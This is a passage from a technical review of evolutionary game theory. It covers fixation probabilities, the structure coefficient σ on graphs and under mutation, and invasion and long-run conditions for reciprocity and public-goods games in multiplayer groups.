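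In the condition for ρ_A > 1/N, A's advantage when i players use A has weight N − i. The weight is larger when A is rare because most invasions fail early. A B-mutant's invasion starts when B is rare, so the same advantage counts against B with weight i. Subtracting ρ_B from ρ_A adds the two weights, which gives N − i + i = N at every i. All shares of A therefore have the same weight, and the average share is 1/2.

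For tit-for-tat against always-defect, the condition is n > 2.5 + 5/(N − 2). The number of rounds must therefore exceed 5 in a population of four, 3.13 in a population of ten and 2.55 in a population of 100.

The one-half rule is also less sensitive to population size than the one-third rule. Its derivation needs each fitness ratio to be close to 1, which requires a small w but not a small Nw. At 2.75 rounds with w = 0.001, the ratio ρ_A/ρ_B is about 1.02 for N = 100, 1.28 for N = 1,000 and 12 for N = 10,000. The ratio grows exponentially with N, but N does not change whether it is above or below 1. In the ten-round game with N = 100 and w = 0.1, a lone tit-for-tat player takes over about one time in 25 and the ratio is roughly a trillion, so a lone defector among tit-for-tat players has practically no chance of taking over.

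### From fixation probabilities to abundance

If mutations are rare and equally likely to produce A or B, the population leaves all-B at a rate proportional to ρ_A and all-A at a rate proportional to ρ_B, and spends hardly any time in between. Over a long time it must switch equally often in both directions, so

(share of time in all-A) × ρ_B = (share of time in all-B) × ρ_A,

and the share of time in all-A is ρ_A/(ρ_A + ρ_B). This exceeds 1/2 exactly when ρ_A > ρ_B. In the 2.75-round game with w = 0.001, the population plays tit-for-tat 50.5% of the time if N = 100, 56% if N = 1,000 and 92% if N = 10,000.

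*Games on graphs* (Allen and Nowak, 2014) states this equivalence for populations on graphs. *A mathematical formalism for natural selection with arbitrary spatial and genetic structure* (Allen and McAvoy, 2018) proves it for a much wider class of models, including organisms with two copies of each gene. It compares four definitions of which type selection favours: one uses fixation probabilities, one uses the average share over time, and two use the expected change in share due to selection. All four agree when mutation is rare enough.

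Mutation must be rare enough that each mutant's lineage dies out or takes over before the next mutant appears. This requirement can be strict. McAvoy and Wakeley (2022), in *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory*, point out that when two types can coexist for a long time, the highest mutation rate that satisfies it falls exponentially with population size. Coordination games largely avoid this problem because payoffs push the population away from mixtures. When mutation is frequent, the ratio ρ_A/ρ_B is no longer meaningful, and the natural test is whether A makes up more than half the population on average.

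### One number for the whole structure

On a graph, the two fixation probabilities are usually hard to calculate. But the condition for long-run success has the same form for a very large family of populations. Tarnita, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2009), in *Strategy selection in structured populations*, proved that under weak selection A makes up more than half the population on average exactly when

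σa + b > c + σd.

The structure coefficient σ depends on the population structure, its size, the update rule and the mutation rate, but not on the payoffs. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

1. The probabilities of moving from one state of the population to another change smoothly with w near w = 0.
2. The update rule treats the two strategies alike, so that A and B differ only in their payoffs.
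3. Selection does not work against A in the game with b = 1 and a = c = d = 0, where only A-players who meet B-players earn anything.

The proof has two steps. The first shows that the condition is linear in the payoffs. A's average share is a sum over all possible states of the population, each weighted by how much of the time the population spends in it. At w = 0 the average is 1/2, by the second assumption. Payoffs enter the model only in the products wa, wb, wc and wd, so the first-order effect of w is a sum of fixed multiples of a, b, c and d. A is favoured when this effect is positive, which can be written as

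K_1 a + K_2 b > K_3 c + K_4 d.

The second step swaps the labels. If A is called B and B is called A, the matrix (a, b, c, d) becomes (d, c, b, a). B is therefore favoured when K_1 d + K_2 c > K_3 b + K_4 a. A is favoured when the reverse holds:

K_4 a + K_3 b > K_2 c + K_1 d.

This inequality and the first one must hold for the same games, so their coefficients are proportional. If K_4 = λK_1, then K_1 = λK_4 too, so λ = 1, which gives K_1 = K_4 and K_2 = K_3. Dividing by K_2 leaves one number, σ = K_1/K_2. The third assumption only ensures that K_2 is not negative, since dividing by a negative number would reverse the inequality.

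The condition can be rearranged as σ(a − d) > c − b. Here a − d is how much more A earns against its own type than B earns against its own, and c − b is B's advantage over A when the two meet. A σ above 1 gives more weight to meetings within a type, as if players met their own type more often. The condition becomes a > d if σ is infinite and b > c if σ is zero.

The donation game is enough to find σ. Its payoffs turn the condition into σ(benefit − cost) − cost > benefit, so for σ > 1 cooperation is favoured when

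benefit/cost > (σ + 1)/(σ − 1).

Conversely, if R is the critical ratio in the donation game, then σ = (R + 1)/(R − 1). Finding σ this way is much easier, because the donation game only requires the probability that two individuals have the same strategy, while the general game appears to require probabilities for three. For death–birth updating, the known threshold k gives σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1), which also applies to coordination games.

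### Values of σ

The table lists σ for rare mutation. For tit-for-tat against always-defect, the condition becomes 2nσ > 5, so the number of rounds n must exceed 2.5/σ.

| Structure and update rule | σ for N individuals | σ for very large N | Benefit/cost must exceed | Rounds for tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | (N − 2)/N | 1 | no ratio is enough | 2.5 |
| Regular graph, birth–death | (N − 2)/N | 1 | no ratio is enough | 2.5 |
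| Regular graph, death–birth | [(k + 1)N − 4k]/[(k − 1)N] | (k + 1)/(k − 1) | k | 2.5(k − 1)/(k + 1) |
| Regular graph, imitation | [k + 3 − 4(k + 1)/N]/(k + 1) | (k + 3)/(k + 1) | k + 2 | 2.5(k + 1)/(k + 3) |
| Ring (two neighbours), death–birth | (3N − 8)/N | 3 | 2 | any number |
| Star, death–birth | 1 | 1 | no ratio is enough | 2.5 |
| Star, birth–death | (N³ − 4N² + 8N − 8)/(N³ − 2N² + 8) | 1 | no ratio is enough | 2.5 |
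| Phenotype space, death–birth | depends on mutation rates | at most 1 + √3 ≈ 2.73 | at least 2.15 | any number at the maximum |

Tarnita and colleagues note that the well-mixed value (N − 2)/N also appears in the 1993 model in which players choose best replies and rarely make mistakes. The value holds at any selection intensity and mutation rate for many update rules, including pairwise comparison.

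For birth–death updating, they found the same value on a ring as in a well-mixed population, which are respectively the sparsest and densest connected regular graphs. They conjectured that it holds on every regular graph, and Allen and Nowak proved it for graphs that look the same from every node. The one-half rule is therefore unchanged on such graphs under birth–death updating.

On a star, one individual is the hub and everyone else is linked only to it. The average number of neighbours is close to two, as on a ring, but under death–birth updating σ is 1 instead of 3. When someone on the outside dies, the hub fills the place without competition. Competition occurs only when the hub dies, and then all the rivals have just played against the hub. If the hub played A, the comparison is between a and c, and if it played B, between b and d. The payoffs therefore affect the outcome only through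 a − c and b − d. The condition σa + b > c + σd can be written in terms of these two differences only when σ = 1. This argument works for any mutation rate and for any star with at least three individuals.

In phenotype space, another kind of structure, each individual has a phenotype, a whole number that stands for some visible trait, and plays only with those who have the same number. Offspring inherit their parent's number, which occasionally mutates up or down by one. Individuals compete for places with the whole population. When phenotypes mutate often enough, individuals with the same number tend to be close relatives and so to share a strategy, which raises σ towards 1 + √3.

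More mobility can also hinder cooperation. In another model in the same paper, individuals belong to sets, such as clubs, and play with fellow members. Offspring usually join the parent's set but sometimes choose one at random. With ten sets and one membership each, the formula gives σ of about 1.6 when one individual switches sets every four generations, 2.8 at about 1.75 switches per generation, and 1.8 at ten switches per generation. σ is lower with very little switching because everyone ends up in the same set, and lower with a lot of switching because a set is no longer a group of relatives.

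### Choosing the efficient equilibrium

In a well-mixed population, the one-half rule selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, even when the other equilibrium is better for everyone. A σ above 1 can shift selection to the better equilibrium because it gives extra weight to a − d, the payoff difference between the two equilibria.

In the stag hunt with a = 5, b = 0, c = 3 and d = 3, stag is favoured when 2σ > 3, or σ > 1.5. On a large regular graph with death–birth updating, σ is 2 with three neighbours and 5/3 with four, so the population mostly hunts stag. With five neighbours σ is exactly 1.5, and with six or more the population mostly hunts hare. In Skyrms's version, where a shared stag is worth only 4 to each hunter, σ would have to exceed 3, and even on a ring it never quite reaches 3.

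The risk-dominant strategy still prevailed on Ellison's ring, because a best-reply player at the edge of a block responds only to its own neighbours. Under death–birth updating, a stag hunter competing for an empty place often has other stag hunters on the side away from it.

In the running example with ten neighbours, σ = 11/9 and tit-for-tat needs 2.5 × 9/11 ≈ 2.05 rounds instead of 2.5. In a well-mixed population a game of this length has a barrier of about 0.92. The transformed matrix of the previous section leads to the same number. Applying the one-half rule to it gives

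a + b − c − d + 2H > 0,

and inserting H for death–birth updating gives k(k + 1)a + k(k − 1)b > k(k − 1)c + k(k + 1)d, which is the σ rule with σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1). Smaller populations need slightly longer games: 2.06 rounds at N = 500 and 2.12 at N = 100.

### Why σ does not settle whether a mutant is favoured to invade

When each player has ten neighbours, a lone tit-for-tat player is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant only if the game lasts more than 2.24 rounds. Between 2.05 and 2.24 rounds it is less likely to do so, but a large population with rare mutation still plays tit-for-tat more than half the time.

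The condition for ρ_A > 1/N is also linear in the payoffs:

λ_1 a + λ_2 b > λ_3 c + λ_4 d.

But here swapping the labels does not reduce the number of coefficients. The proof for σ used the fact that "A is favoured" and "B is favoured" were opposites, whereas selection can oppose invasion by both kinds of mutant. Adding the same amount to all four payoffs makes no difference under weak selection, so λ_1 + λ_2 = λ_3 + λ_4. This is the only general restriction, and since the overall scale is arbitrary, two free coefficients remain.

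The σ rule follows from the two invasion conditions. Under weak selection, ρ_A − 1/N is proportional to λ_1 a + λ_2 b − λ_3 c − λ_4 d, and ρ_B − 1/N is proportional to λ_1 d + λ_2 c − λ_3 b − λ_4 a, with the same factor. Subtracting the second from the first gives

σ = (λ_1 + λ_4)/(λ_2 + λ_3).

For the well-mixed population, the coefficients N − 2, 2N − 1, N + 1 and 2N − 4 give the expected ratio, 3(N − 2)/(3N). On a large regular graph with death–birth updating, the two sums are 3k(k + 1) and 3k(k − 1). Tarnita and colleagues used this method to obtain the birth–death value for the star.

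The subtraction loses information, so selection can favour different mutants in two populations with the same σ. A well-mixed population and a large graph with three neighbours per player and birth–death updating both have σ = 1, and in both, tit-for-tat prevails in the long run above 2.5 rounds. But selection favours the invasion of a lone tit-for-tat player above 3 rounds in the well-mixed population and above 2.63 on the graph, so at 2.8 rounds it favours invasion only on the graph.

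In games where a + d = b + c, such as the donation game, a strategy A that meets the σ condition also has ρ_A > 1/N > ρ_B.

### Exact results for any graph

Most real networks are not regular. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) gives an exact way to calculate σ for any connected graph, including graphs whose links differ in strength. The method traces lines of descent backwards in time. Under death–birth updating without selection, each individual's parent occupied a random neighbouring place, so a line of descent is a random walk on the graph. The lines of two individuals merge at their most recent common ancestor, and the average time this takes is their coalescence time.

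Let τ_ij be the coalescence time for the individuals at nodes i and j. In each time unit, one of the two walkers, chosen at random, moves to a neighbour. This gives one equation per pair:

τ_ij = 1 + (average of τ after a move by the first or the second walker), with τ_ii = 0.

These times measure how alike two individuals tend to be. If one mutant appears at a random place, τ_ij equals the expected total time during which i and j have different strategies before one strategy takes over.

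Three averages are enough to find σ. Choose a starting node with probability proportional to its number of links and walk one, two or three steps. Let t_1, t_2 and t_3 be the average coalescence times between the two ends of these walks. A cooperator competes for empty places with individuals two steps away, so it must earn more than they do. It always pays the cost, whereas a competitor pays only while it also cooperates, so the extra cost is proportional to t_2. The cooperator's benefits come from neighbours one step away, and the competitor's from individuals three steps away from the cooperator. The cooperator's extra benefit is proportional to t_3 − t_1. Cooperation is favoured when

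benefit × (t_3 − t_1) > cost × t_2,

which gives σ = (t_2 + t_3 − t_1)/(t_1 + t_2 − t_3).

Four individuals in a row make a small example. Solving the equations gives these times:

| Pair | Coalescence time |
|---|---|
| An end and its neighbour | 15/7 |
| The two in the middle | 23/7 |
| Two steps apart | 32/7 |
| The two ends | 39/7 |

The averages are t_1 = 53/21, t_2 = 32/21 and t_3 = 61/21. The second is the smallest because a two-step walk often returns to its start. The critical ratio is 32/(61 − 53) = 4, so σ = 5/3 and tit-for-tat needs 1.5 rounds. This is the smallest unweighted graph on which selection can favour cooperation, and the only one of the six connected graphs with four nodes that allows it.

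On a regular graph, t_1 = N − 1, t_2 = N − 2 and t_3 = N + N/k − 3. For k = 10 neighbours and N = 100, these are 99, 98 and 107. The critical ratio is 98/8 = 12.25, the same finite-population threshold as in the previous section. The calculation does not assume that the graph is free of triangles.

### Which networks help cooperation

Allen and colleagues applied the method to 1.3 million random graphs of 100 to 150 individuals, generated by ten different procedures. In 71% of them, cooperation succeeds if the benefit is large enough. The required benefit-to-cost ratio was always higher than the average number of neighbours, but it varied widely among graphs with the same average. Even knowing how many neighbours each individual has is not enough to determine the required ratio, since some graphs of six individuals have the same neighbour counts but different required ratios.

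Strong ties between pairs help cooperation most. Suppose everyone in a large population has one partner and ten other contacts. If all eleven links are equally strong, the critical ratio is 11. If the link to the partner is ten times as strong as each of the others, the ratio falls to 3.6. Small changes to a network can also have large effects. Cooperation cannot succeed on a single star, but it succeeds on two large stars joined at their hubs when the ratio is above 2.5.

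Dense networks are better for reciprocity than the donation game suggests. If σ is 1.01, unconditional cooperation needs a benefit of 201 times the cost, but tit-for-tat needs only 2.48 rounds. Allen and colleagues found that networks of zebras and wild asses behave like well-mixed populations if every recorded association counts as a link, but can support cooperation if the links emphasise preferred companions. Which result applies depends on how links are defined, and that definition can't be derived from the mathematics.

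A lower critical ratio also does not mean that a network gives cooperators a larger advantage. Under weak selection a lone cooperator takes over with probability

1/N + (w/2N) × [benefit × (t_3 − t_1) − cost × t_2].

This fixation probability is a straight line when plotted against the benefit. The critical ratio marks where the line crosses 1/N, but the line's slope depends on t_3 − t_1, so the lines for two networks can cross each other at a higher benefit. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) therefore warns that the ratio is only part of the comparison between two structures.

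Allen and colleagues found that the thresholds agreed very well with simulations on graphs of 100 individuals. The simulations used w = 0.025 and a cost of 1, so cooperation reduced fitness by 2.5%, the same reduction measured for a cooperative behaviour in yeast.

The main practical limit is computing power. A population of N has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which means 4,950 equations for 100 individuals and about 500,000 for 1,000. According to Wang and colleagues, a laptop runs out of memory at around 1,000 individuals, and the largest population in the literature has about 5,000. The same laptop can easily simulate a lattice of 160,000. Computation grows only as a power of N, which is not expected for strong selection. Allen and colleagues cite a proof that no method with such growth can exist for arbitrary selection intensity unless P = NP, which would mean that a large class of problems that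 seem intractable can be solved efficiently.

### What mutation does to σ

Mutation breaks up clusters of relatives who share a strategy. In Allen and Nowak's model, offspring adopt a random strategy with probability u and otherwise copy the parent. To account for mutation, Allen and Nowak replace coalescence times with the probability that no mutation separates two individuals from their common ancestor.

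For a very large ring with death–birth updating, their formula simplifies to

σ = (2 + y)/(2 − y),

where y is this probability for two neighbours, and the critical benefit/cost ratio is 2/y.

| Mutation probability u | y | σ | Benefit/cost must exceed | Rounds for tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | any number |
| 0.001 | 0.96 | 2.83 | 2.09 | any number |
| 0.01 | 0.87 | 2.53 | 2.31 | any number |
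| 0.1 | 0.63 | 1.91 | 3.19 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 7.46 | 1.91 |

Mutation makes little difference on this ring when strategies are genetic, because u is tiny, but it matters a good deal when strategies spread by imitation and people often try one at random. In simulations by Tarnita and colleagues, σ also declined on a ring of five, from its theoretical value of 1.4 for rare mutation to 1.27 at u = 0.2.

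Under birth–death updating, mutation also works against whichever strategy is doing better, because the type that reproduces more has more mutant offspring, and half of these switch to the other type. Under death–birth updating, everyone dies at the same rate, and mutation affects σ only by weakening clustering.

On irregular networks the effect need not go in one direction. McAvoy and Wakeley give a procedure for calculating σ on any fixed structure at any mutation rate, again by solving a number of equations proportional to N². They compare two kinds of helper. The first helps each neighbour separately and bears a cost each time, as in mutual grooming. The second bears one cost to produce a single benefit, such as a catch of food, and divides it among its neighbours. On a graph of 50 individuals with a few highly connected hubs, selection can favour the second kind even if the benefit is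 only 0.9 times the cost. A helper in a hub bears the cost once and collects shares from many neighbours, and its offspring then fill the places around it. As mutation becomes more frequent, this advantage shrinks to zero and then becomes slightly negative.

The σ theorem does not apply to this second kind of helping, because a neighbour's share depends on how many others receive one. The payoffs therefore depend on where the players are as well as on what they do. McAvoy and Wakeley prove a more general version of the theorem with two coefficients for each pair of locations. The single number σ is enough only if every pair of neighbours plays the same game.

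### Changing games on arbitrary graphs

Pi and colleagues showed that, on regular graphs, games that change independently of what the players do can be replaced by their average. In *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to any graph and to games that change in response to the players' actions.

They derive a condition for ρ_A > 1/N with general payoffs, which cannot be obtained from σ alone. The condition depends on the times at which three lines of descent merge, as well as the coalescence times for pairs. The terms with three lines are multiplied by b + c − a − d, which is zero in the donation game, so they disappear there. In other games they make the calculation much larger, since 100 individuals form about 160,000 groups of three.

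One example mixes the donation game with the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift and both get the full benefit if either clears the road. Two cooperators split the cost, and a lone cooperator pays all of it. On a star with death–birth updating, no benefit-to-cost ratio is large enough to favor cooperation in the donation game alone. If any fixed share of the encounters are snowdrift games, a finite ratio is enough. On a complete graph, where everyone is linked to everyone else, the snowdrift share must be above 3/(2N − 1), or 1.5% for N = 100.

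Clearing the road alone is better than staying stuck if the benefit exceeds the cost, so a rare cooperator can do well in the snowdrift game without any help from the network. The two criteria also have different thresholds in this example. With N = 100, a complete graph and equal shares of the two games, selection favours the invasion of a lone cooperator once the benefit is 2.8 times the cost, but favours cooperation in the long run only above 3.6. The long-run condition is harder to meet here because each strategy in this mixture does better when rare, whereas in a coordination game it is the easier of the two.

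Zhang and colleagues find that changing the game in response to players' behaviour helps cooperation in donation games, but not in snowdrift games or in two-player public goods games, where the players share the benefit of each contribution equally.

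## Thresholds when more than two play at once

All the games so far involve two players at a time, even on graphs, where someone with ten neighbours plays ten separate games. But some activities need a larger group, such as the hunts of lionesses in Etosha National Park, where some lie in ambush while others drive the prey towards them from the sides. Two lionesses are too few for this. Gokhale and Traulsen (2010), in *Evolutionary games in the multiverse*, use this hunt as an example of a game where each player's position also matters. They show that if groups form at random, one can average the payoffs over the possible positions, so that only the number of A-players in the group matters.

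### Two sums in place of two thresholds

Suppose groups of m players form at random in a large well-mixed population. When j of the other m − 1 members play A, an A-player earns a_j and a B-player earns b_j. When m = 2, the payoffs a_1, a_0, b_1 and b_0 are the two-player payoffs a, b, c and d.

If a share x of the population plays A, the probability that exactly j of the m − 1 partners do so is C(m − 1, j) x^j (1 − x)^(m−1−j), where C(m − 1, j) is the number of ways to choose j partners out of m − 1. A's payoff advantage at share x is therefore

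D(x) = Σ_j C(m − 1, j) x^j (1 − x)^(m−1−j) (a_j − b_j),

where j runs from 0 to m − 1. With two players D(x) is a straight line. With more it is usually a curve, but under weak selection the effects of the advantage at different shares still add up as before. A is favoured in the long run if the plain average of D(x) over all shares is positive, and favoured to invade if the average with weights of 1 − x is positive.

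Each term of the plain average contains the integral of x^j (1 − x)^(m−1−j) from 0 to 1, which is j!(m − 1 − j)!/m!. Multiplying it by C(m − 1, j) gives 1/m, whatever j is. So if one first draws the share x at random, with all values equally likely, and then draws m − 1 partners, every number of A-partners from 0 to m − 1 is equally likely. The extra factor of 1 − x changes the result from 1/m to (m − j)/[m(m + 1)], which falls steadily as j rises. After multiplying out the common factors, the two conditions for a large population are:

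- **Favoured to invade:** Σ (m − j)(a_j − b_j) > 0
- **Favoured in the long run:** Σ (a_j − b_j) > 0

For m = 2, the invasion sum is 2(b − d) + (a − c), which is positive when a + 2b > c + 2d. This is the one-third rule. The long-run sum is positive when a + b > c + d, which is the one-half rule. In a group of three, the invasion condition weights A's advantage by 3 when both partners play B, by 2 when one does, and by 1 when neither does.

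Kurokawa and Ihara (2009), in *Emergence of cooperation in public goods games*, and Gokhale and Traulsen derived both conditions for the Moran process. Chalub and Souza (2014), in *Fixation in Large Populations*, obtained them from the integrals used here. For a population of N, Gokhale and Traulsen's exact versions are

invasion: Σ [N(m − j) − j − 1] a_j > (N + 1) Σ (m − j) b_j − m(m + 1) b_0
long run: N Σ a_j − m a_(m−1) > N Σ b_j − m b_0.

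If fitness is an exponential function of payoff, the long-run condition holds at any selection intensity, but the invasion condition requires weak selection. Wu, Traulsen and Gokhale (2013), in *Dynamic Properties of Evolutionary Multi-player Games in Finite Populations*, prove that as selection strengthens, the fixation probability ρ_A either rises throughout, falls throughout, or rises to one peak and then falls. Therefore, if ρ_A is below 1/N under weak selection, it stays below 1/N as selection strengthens.

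### A proof from family trees

The integrals rely on the Moran process replacing one individual at a time. In *On the Robustness of the Extension of the One-Third Law of Evolution*, Lessard (2011) proves the invasion condition for a much wider class of models by tracing ancestry, as Pfaffelhuber and Vogt did for pairs.

A's chance of taking over equals its starting share, 1/N, plus the sum of all expected later changes in its share. Under weak selection, each expected change is proportional to x(1 − x)D(x), and to first order we can average this quantity over histories without selection. A sample of m + 1 individuals at some later time in such a history consists of a focal player, the m − 1 partners in the group, and a competitor for the focal player's place. The term a_j − b_j is weighted by the time during which the focal player and exactly j partners play A while the competitor and the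 remaining partners play B.

Every A-player descends from the one mutant, so, traced backwards, the lines of descent of the focal player and the j partners must merge into one that leads to this mutant, and none of the other lines may join it. In a large population, lines merge two at a time, and every pair is equally likely to be next. Lessard works back through the mergers one by one, reducing each sample to a smaller one, and finds that, over the whole invasion, a random sample contains exactly i A-players for a time proportional to 1/i. Lessard calls it "rather surprising" that the number of B-players in the sample makes no difference.

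The weight on a_j − b_j follows from this. The sample must contain j + 1 A-players, the focal player must be one of them, and the competitor must be one of the m − j B-players among the other m individuals:

1/(j + 1) × (j + 1)/(m + 1) × (m − j)/m = (m − j)/[m(m + 1)].

The j + 1 cancels, leaving the same weights as the integral.

The proof covers the Moran process, the Wright–Fisher model, in which a new generation replaces the whole population at once, and many models in between. It requires that, without selection, all individuals have the same prospects and that mergers of three lines at once are much rarer than mergers of two. The second condition rules out populations in which one individual sometimes leaves a large part of the next generation, but Lessard considers this unlikely in most real situations.

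### Reciprocity in a group

Kurokawa and Ihara apply the conditions to a repeated dilemma for groups. In each round, every member can contribute to a common pot. The pot grows, and all members share it equally, whether or not they contributed. Defectors never contribute. Reciprocators contribute in the first round and continue only as long as everyone contributed in the previous round, so a single defector ends all cooperation after one round.

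Here A is a reciprocator and B is a defector. If at least one partner defects, a reciprocator earns L less than a defector would in the same position, and this loss occurs in the first round. If all the partners reciprocate, a reciprocator earns G more than a defector would. In the earlier two-player notation, L = d − b and G = a − c. In the running example of tit-for-tat over n rounds, L = 1 and G = 2n − 4.

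All m − 1 partners reciprocate with probability x^(m−1), so the payoff advantage is

D(x) = G x^(m−1) − L(1 − x^(m−1)),

and the invasion barrier, where it equals zero, is

x* = [L/(G + L)]^(1/(m−1)).

Only the case j = m − 1 brings the gain G, and its weight in the invasion sum is 1. The other weights, m down to 2, add up to m(m + 1)/2 − 1. Reciprocity is therefore favoured to invade if

G/L > m(m + 1)/2 − 1, or x* < [2/(m(m + 1))]^(1/(m−1)).

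In the long-run sum there is one gain against m − 1 losses, so the condition is

G/L > m − 1, or x* < (1/m)^(1/(m−1)).

| Group size m | To invade: G/L above | To invade: barrier below | Long run: G/L above | Long run: barrier below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.41 | 2 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 14 | 0.51 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 54 | 0.64 | 9 | 0.77 |

In the table, the permitted barrier is higher in larger groups, yet these groups need a larger gain relative to the loss. A reciprocator gains only if every partner reciprocates, so the actual barrier also rises with group size when G/L stays the same, and it rises faster than the permitted barrier. At G/L = 5 the actual barrier is 0.17 for pairs, 0.41 for groups of three, 0.64 for groups of five and 0.82 for groups of ten. A game that just meets the invasion condition in groups of three therefore fails it in groups of five.

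### Whether larger groups help

Kurokawa and Ihara were responding to the argument that direct reciprocity cannot explain cooperation in large groups because its basin of attraction becomes tiny. That argument leaves out random drift, which makes a small basin less of an obstacle in a large group than in a pair. Kurokawa and Ihara therefore conclude that larger groups can even help cooperation. Whether they do depends on how G and L change with group size.

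Suppose a contribution costs 1. In one version, every member receives 0.6 from each contribution whatever the group size m, as with a street light. In the other, the pot grows by half and the members divide it, as with food. The game lasts n rounds on average. The loss L is 1 minus what a contributor gets back from their own contribution, and G is the payoff from n rounds of full cooperation minus the payoff from one round of exploiting the others. In the street-light version, L = 0.4 and G = n(0.6m − 1) − 0.6(m − 1).

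| Group size m | Street light: rounds to invade | Street light: rounds for the long run | Food: rounds to invade | Food: rounds for the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 22 | 8 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 94.5 | 18 |

Larger groups make reciprocity much harder if the members have to divide the benefit, but if everyone receives it in full, groups of three to ten need fewer rounds than pairs do. At ten rounds, the barrier in the street-light game rises from 0.22 for pairs to 0.59 for groups of ten, so the basin of reciprocity shrinks from 78% of starting shares to 41%. A lone reciprocator is still more likely to take over than a neutral mutant, because this holds in groups of ten as long as the barrier is no higher than 0.64. With ten rounds, selection favours invasion in groups of up to 24.

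Even here, larger groups are an advantage only up to a point. The losses in the invasion sum grow with the square of m, while the gain from full cooperation grows in proportion to m, so in very large groups the required number of rounds rises by about one for every three extra members. But the long-run requirement keeps falling towards 1.67 rounds.

As with pairs, smaller populations need longer games. For groups of three in the street-light version, the exact conditions are n > 4 + 15/(N − 3) for invasion and n > 2.5 + 7.5/(N − 3) for the long run. A population of ten needs more than 6.1 rounds for invasion and 3.6 for the long run, and a population of 100 needs more than 4.2 and 2.6.

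### A larger basin that loses

In two-player games, the barrier x* alone determines whether selection favors a single cooperator taking over the population and whether it favors cooperation in the long run. In larger groups, the highest barrier at which cooperation is still favored also depends on the shape of D(x), and the strategy with the larger basin of attraction can lose in the long run.

In groups of three with G = 2.3 and L = 1, the barrier is (1/3.3)^(1/2), or about 0.55, so defection has the larger basin of attraction. But the long-run sum is positive (2.3 − 1 − 1 = 0.3), so ρ_A > ρ_B and selection favours reciprocity in the long run.

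The payoff advantage here is D(x) = 3.3x² − 1. A reciprocator's disadvantage below the barrier is at most 1, while its advantage above the barrier rises to 2.3. The area between the curve and zero is 0.37 below the barrier and 0.47 above it. Defection's basin is wider, but selection against reciprocators within it is relatively weak. With N = 10,000 and w = 0.001, ρ_A is about 2.7 times ρ_B, so with rare mutation the population reciprocates about 73% of the time. A lone reciprocator is still less likely to take over than a neutral mutant, because exceeding the neutral probability would require G/L above 5.

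When D(x) is a straight line, the two areas are triangles with the same slope, so the wider one is larger. In two-player games, the barrier's position is therefore enough to tell which area is larger. The same is true in larger groups if each additional A-partner changes a_j − b_j by the same amount, because D(x) is then also a straight line, and the thresholds are again 1/3 and 1/2.

As in two-player games, if A is favoured to invade, it is also favoured in the long run, provided that A does worse than B with few A-partners and better with many. The invasion sum gives more weight to small j, where A does worse, so if A's gains outweigh its losses in that sum, they also do so in the long-run sum, which weights every j equally.

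### How mutation changes the weights

For two players in a well-mixed population, the mutation rate makes no difference to the long-run condition. In groups of three it does. From a formula that Wu and colleagues discuss, A makes up more than half the population on average, under weak selection, if

(μ + 4)(a_0 − b_0 + a_2 − b_2) + 2(μ + 2)(a_1 − b_1) > 0,

where μ is the average number of mutants per generation and each mutant adopts a strategy at random. When μ is close to 0, the three payoff differences count equally. When μ is large, the weights approach 1 : 2 : 1, because frequent mutation keeps the population near an even mixture and a player is then twice as likely to meet one partner of each kind as two A-partners.

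In the example with G = 2.3 and L = 1, reciprocity is more common than defection only while μ is below about 1.7. Above that, defection makes up more than half the population, even though the payoffs are the same.

Weights of 1 : 2 : 1 compare how well the two strategies do when exactly half the population plays A. In a game with one barrier, the strategy with the larger basin does better at that point. Wu and colleagues report the same rule for a different kind of learning, in which people compare their payoff with a level they aspire to rather than with others' payoffs. For groups of m, they show that as many as m − 1 coefficients replace the single structure coefficient σ, so testing one simple game is no longer enough to find the condition for all the others.

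### More than one mixture

D(x) is a polynomial of degree at most m − 1, so it can equal zero at up to m − 1 shares between 0 and 1. Each of these is an interior equilibrium, a mixture in which both strategies earn the same. Stable and unstable mixtures alternate, so at most m/2 of them are stable if m is even and (m − 1)/2 if m is odd. Gokhale and Traulsen show that the maximum of m − 1 interior equilibria is possible only if the differences a_j − b_j switch sign at every step from j = 0 to j = m − 1, though this does not guarantee it. If the differences switch sign only once, there is exactly one interior equilibrium.

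A three-player game in *Evolutionary dynamics of complex multiple games* (Venkateswaran and Gokhale, 2019) has a stable mixture at a share of 0.127 and an unstable one at 0.740, so no single x* describes it. Gokhale and Traulsen find that few games have many interior equilibria when payoffs are drawn at random.

Public goods that need a minimum number of contributors often have two. Suppose that groups of five build a dam, and everyone gets the benefit if enough members contribute. Contributing (A) changes the outcome only if the number of other contributors is exactly one short. In that case a_j − b_j is the benefit minus the cost, and otherwise it is minus the cost. The two conditions then depend on the required number as follows:

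| Contributors needed out of five | To invade: benefit/cost above | Long run: benefit/cost above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 |

The long-run threshold always equals the group size. Averaged over all shares of contributors in the population, a player in a group of five is equally likely to have any number of contributing partners from zero to four, so one player's contribution is decisive one time in five. The invasion threshold rises with the required number of contributors because it gives more weight to the stage when contributors are rare. At that stage, a contribution is much more likely to be decisive in a project that needs two people than in one that needs five.

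In one example, a dam needs two contributors and gives a benefit of four times the cost. Contributors have a higher payoff than defectors only when their share of the population is between 0.08 and 0.5, so there is a barrier at 0.08 and a stable mixture at 0.5. A lone contributor among defectors bears the cost without producing the benefit, and so does worse than everyone else. It is still more likely than a neutral mutant to take over the population, so the invasion condition holds. But a lone defector is even more likely to take over a population of contributors, so the long-run condition fails.

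Among two-player games, this combination is impossible only in coordination games, although Gokhale and Traulsen write that it is impossible for two players in general. The mixture of donation and snowdrift games in the previous section has it at benefit-to-cost ratios between 2.8 and 3.6. When defection is the strict best reply to itself, the combination is possible only with more than two players.

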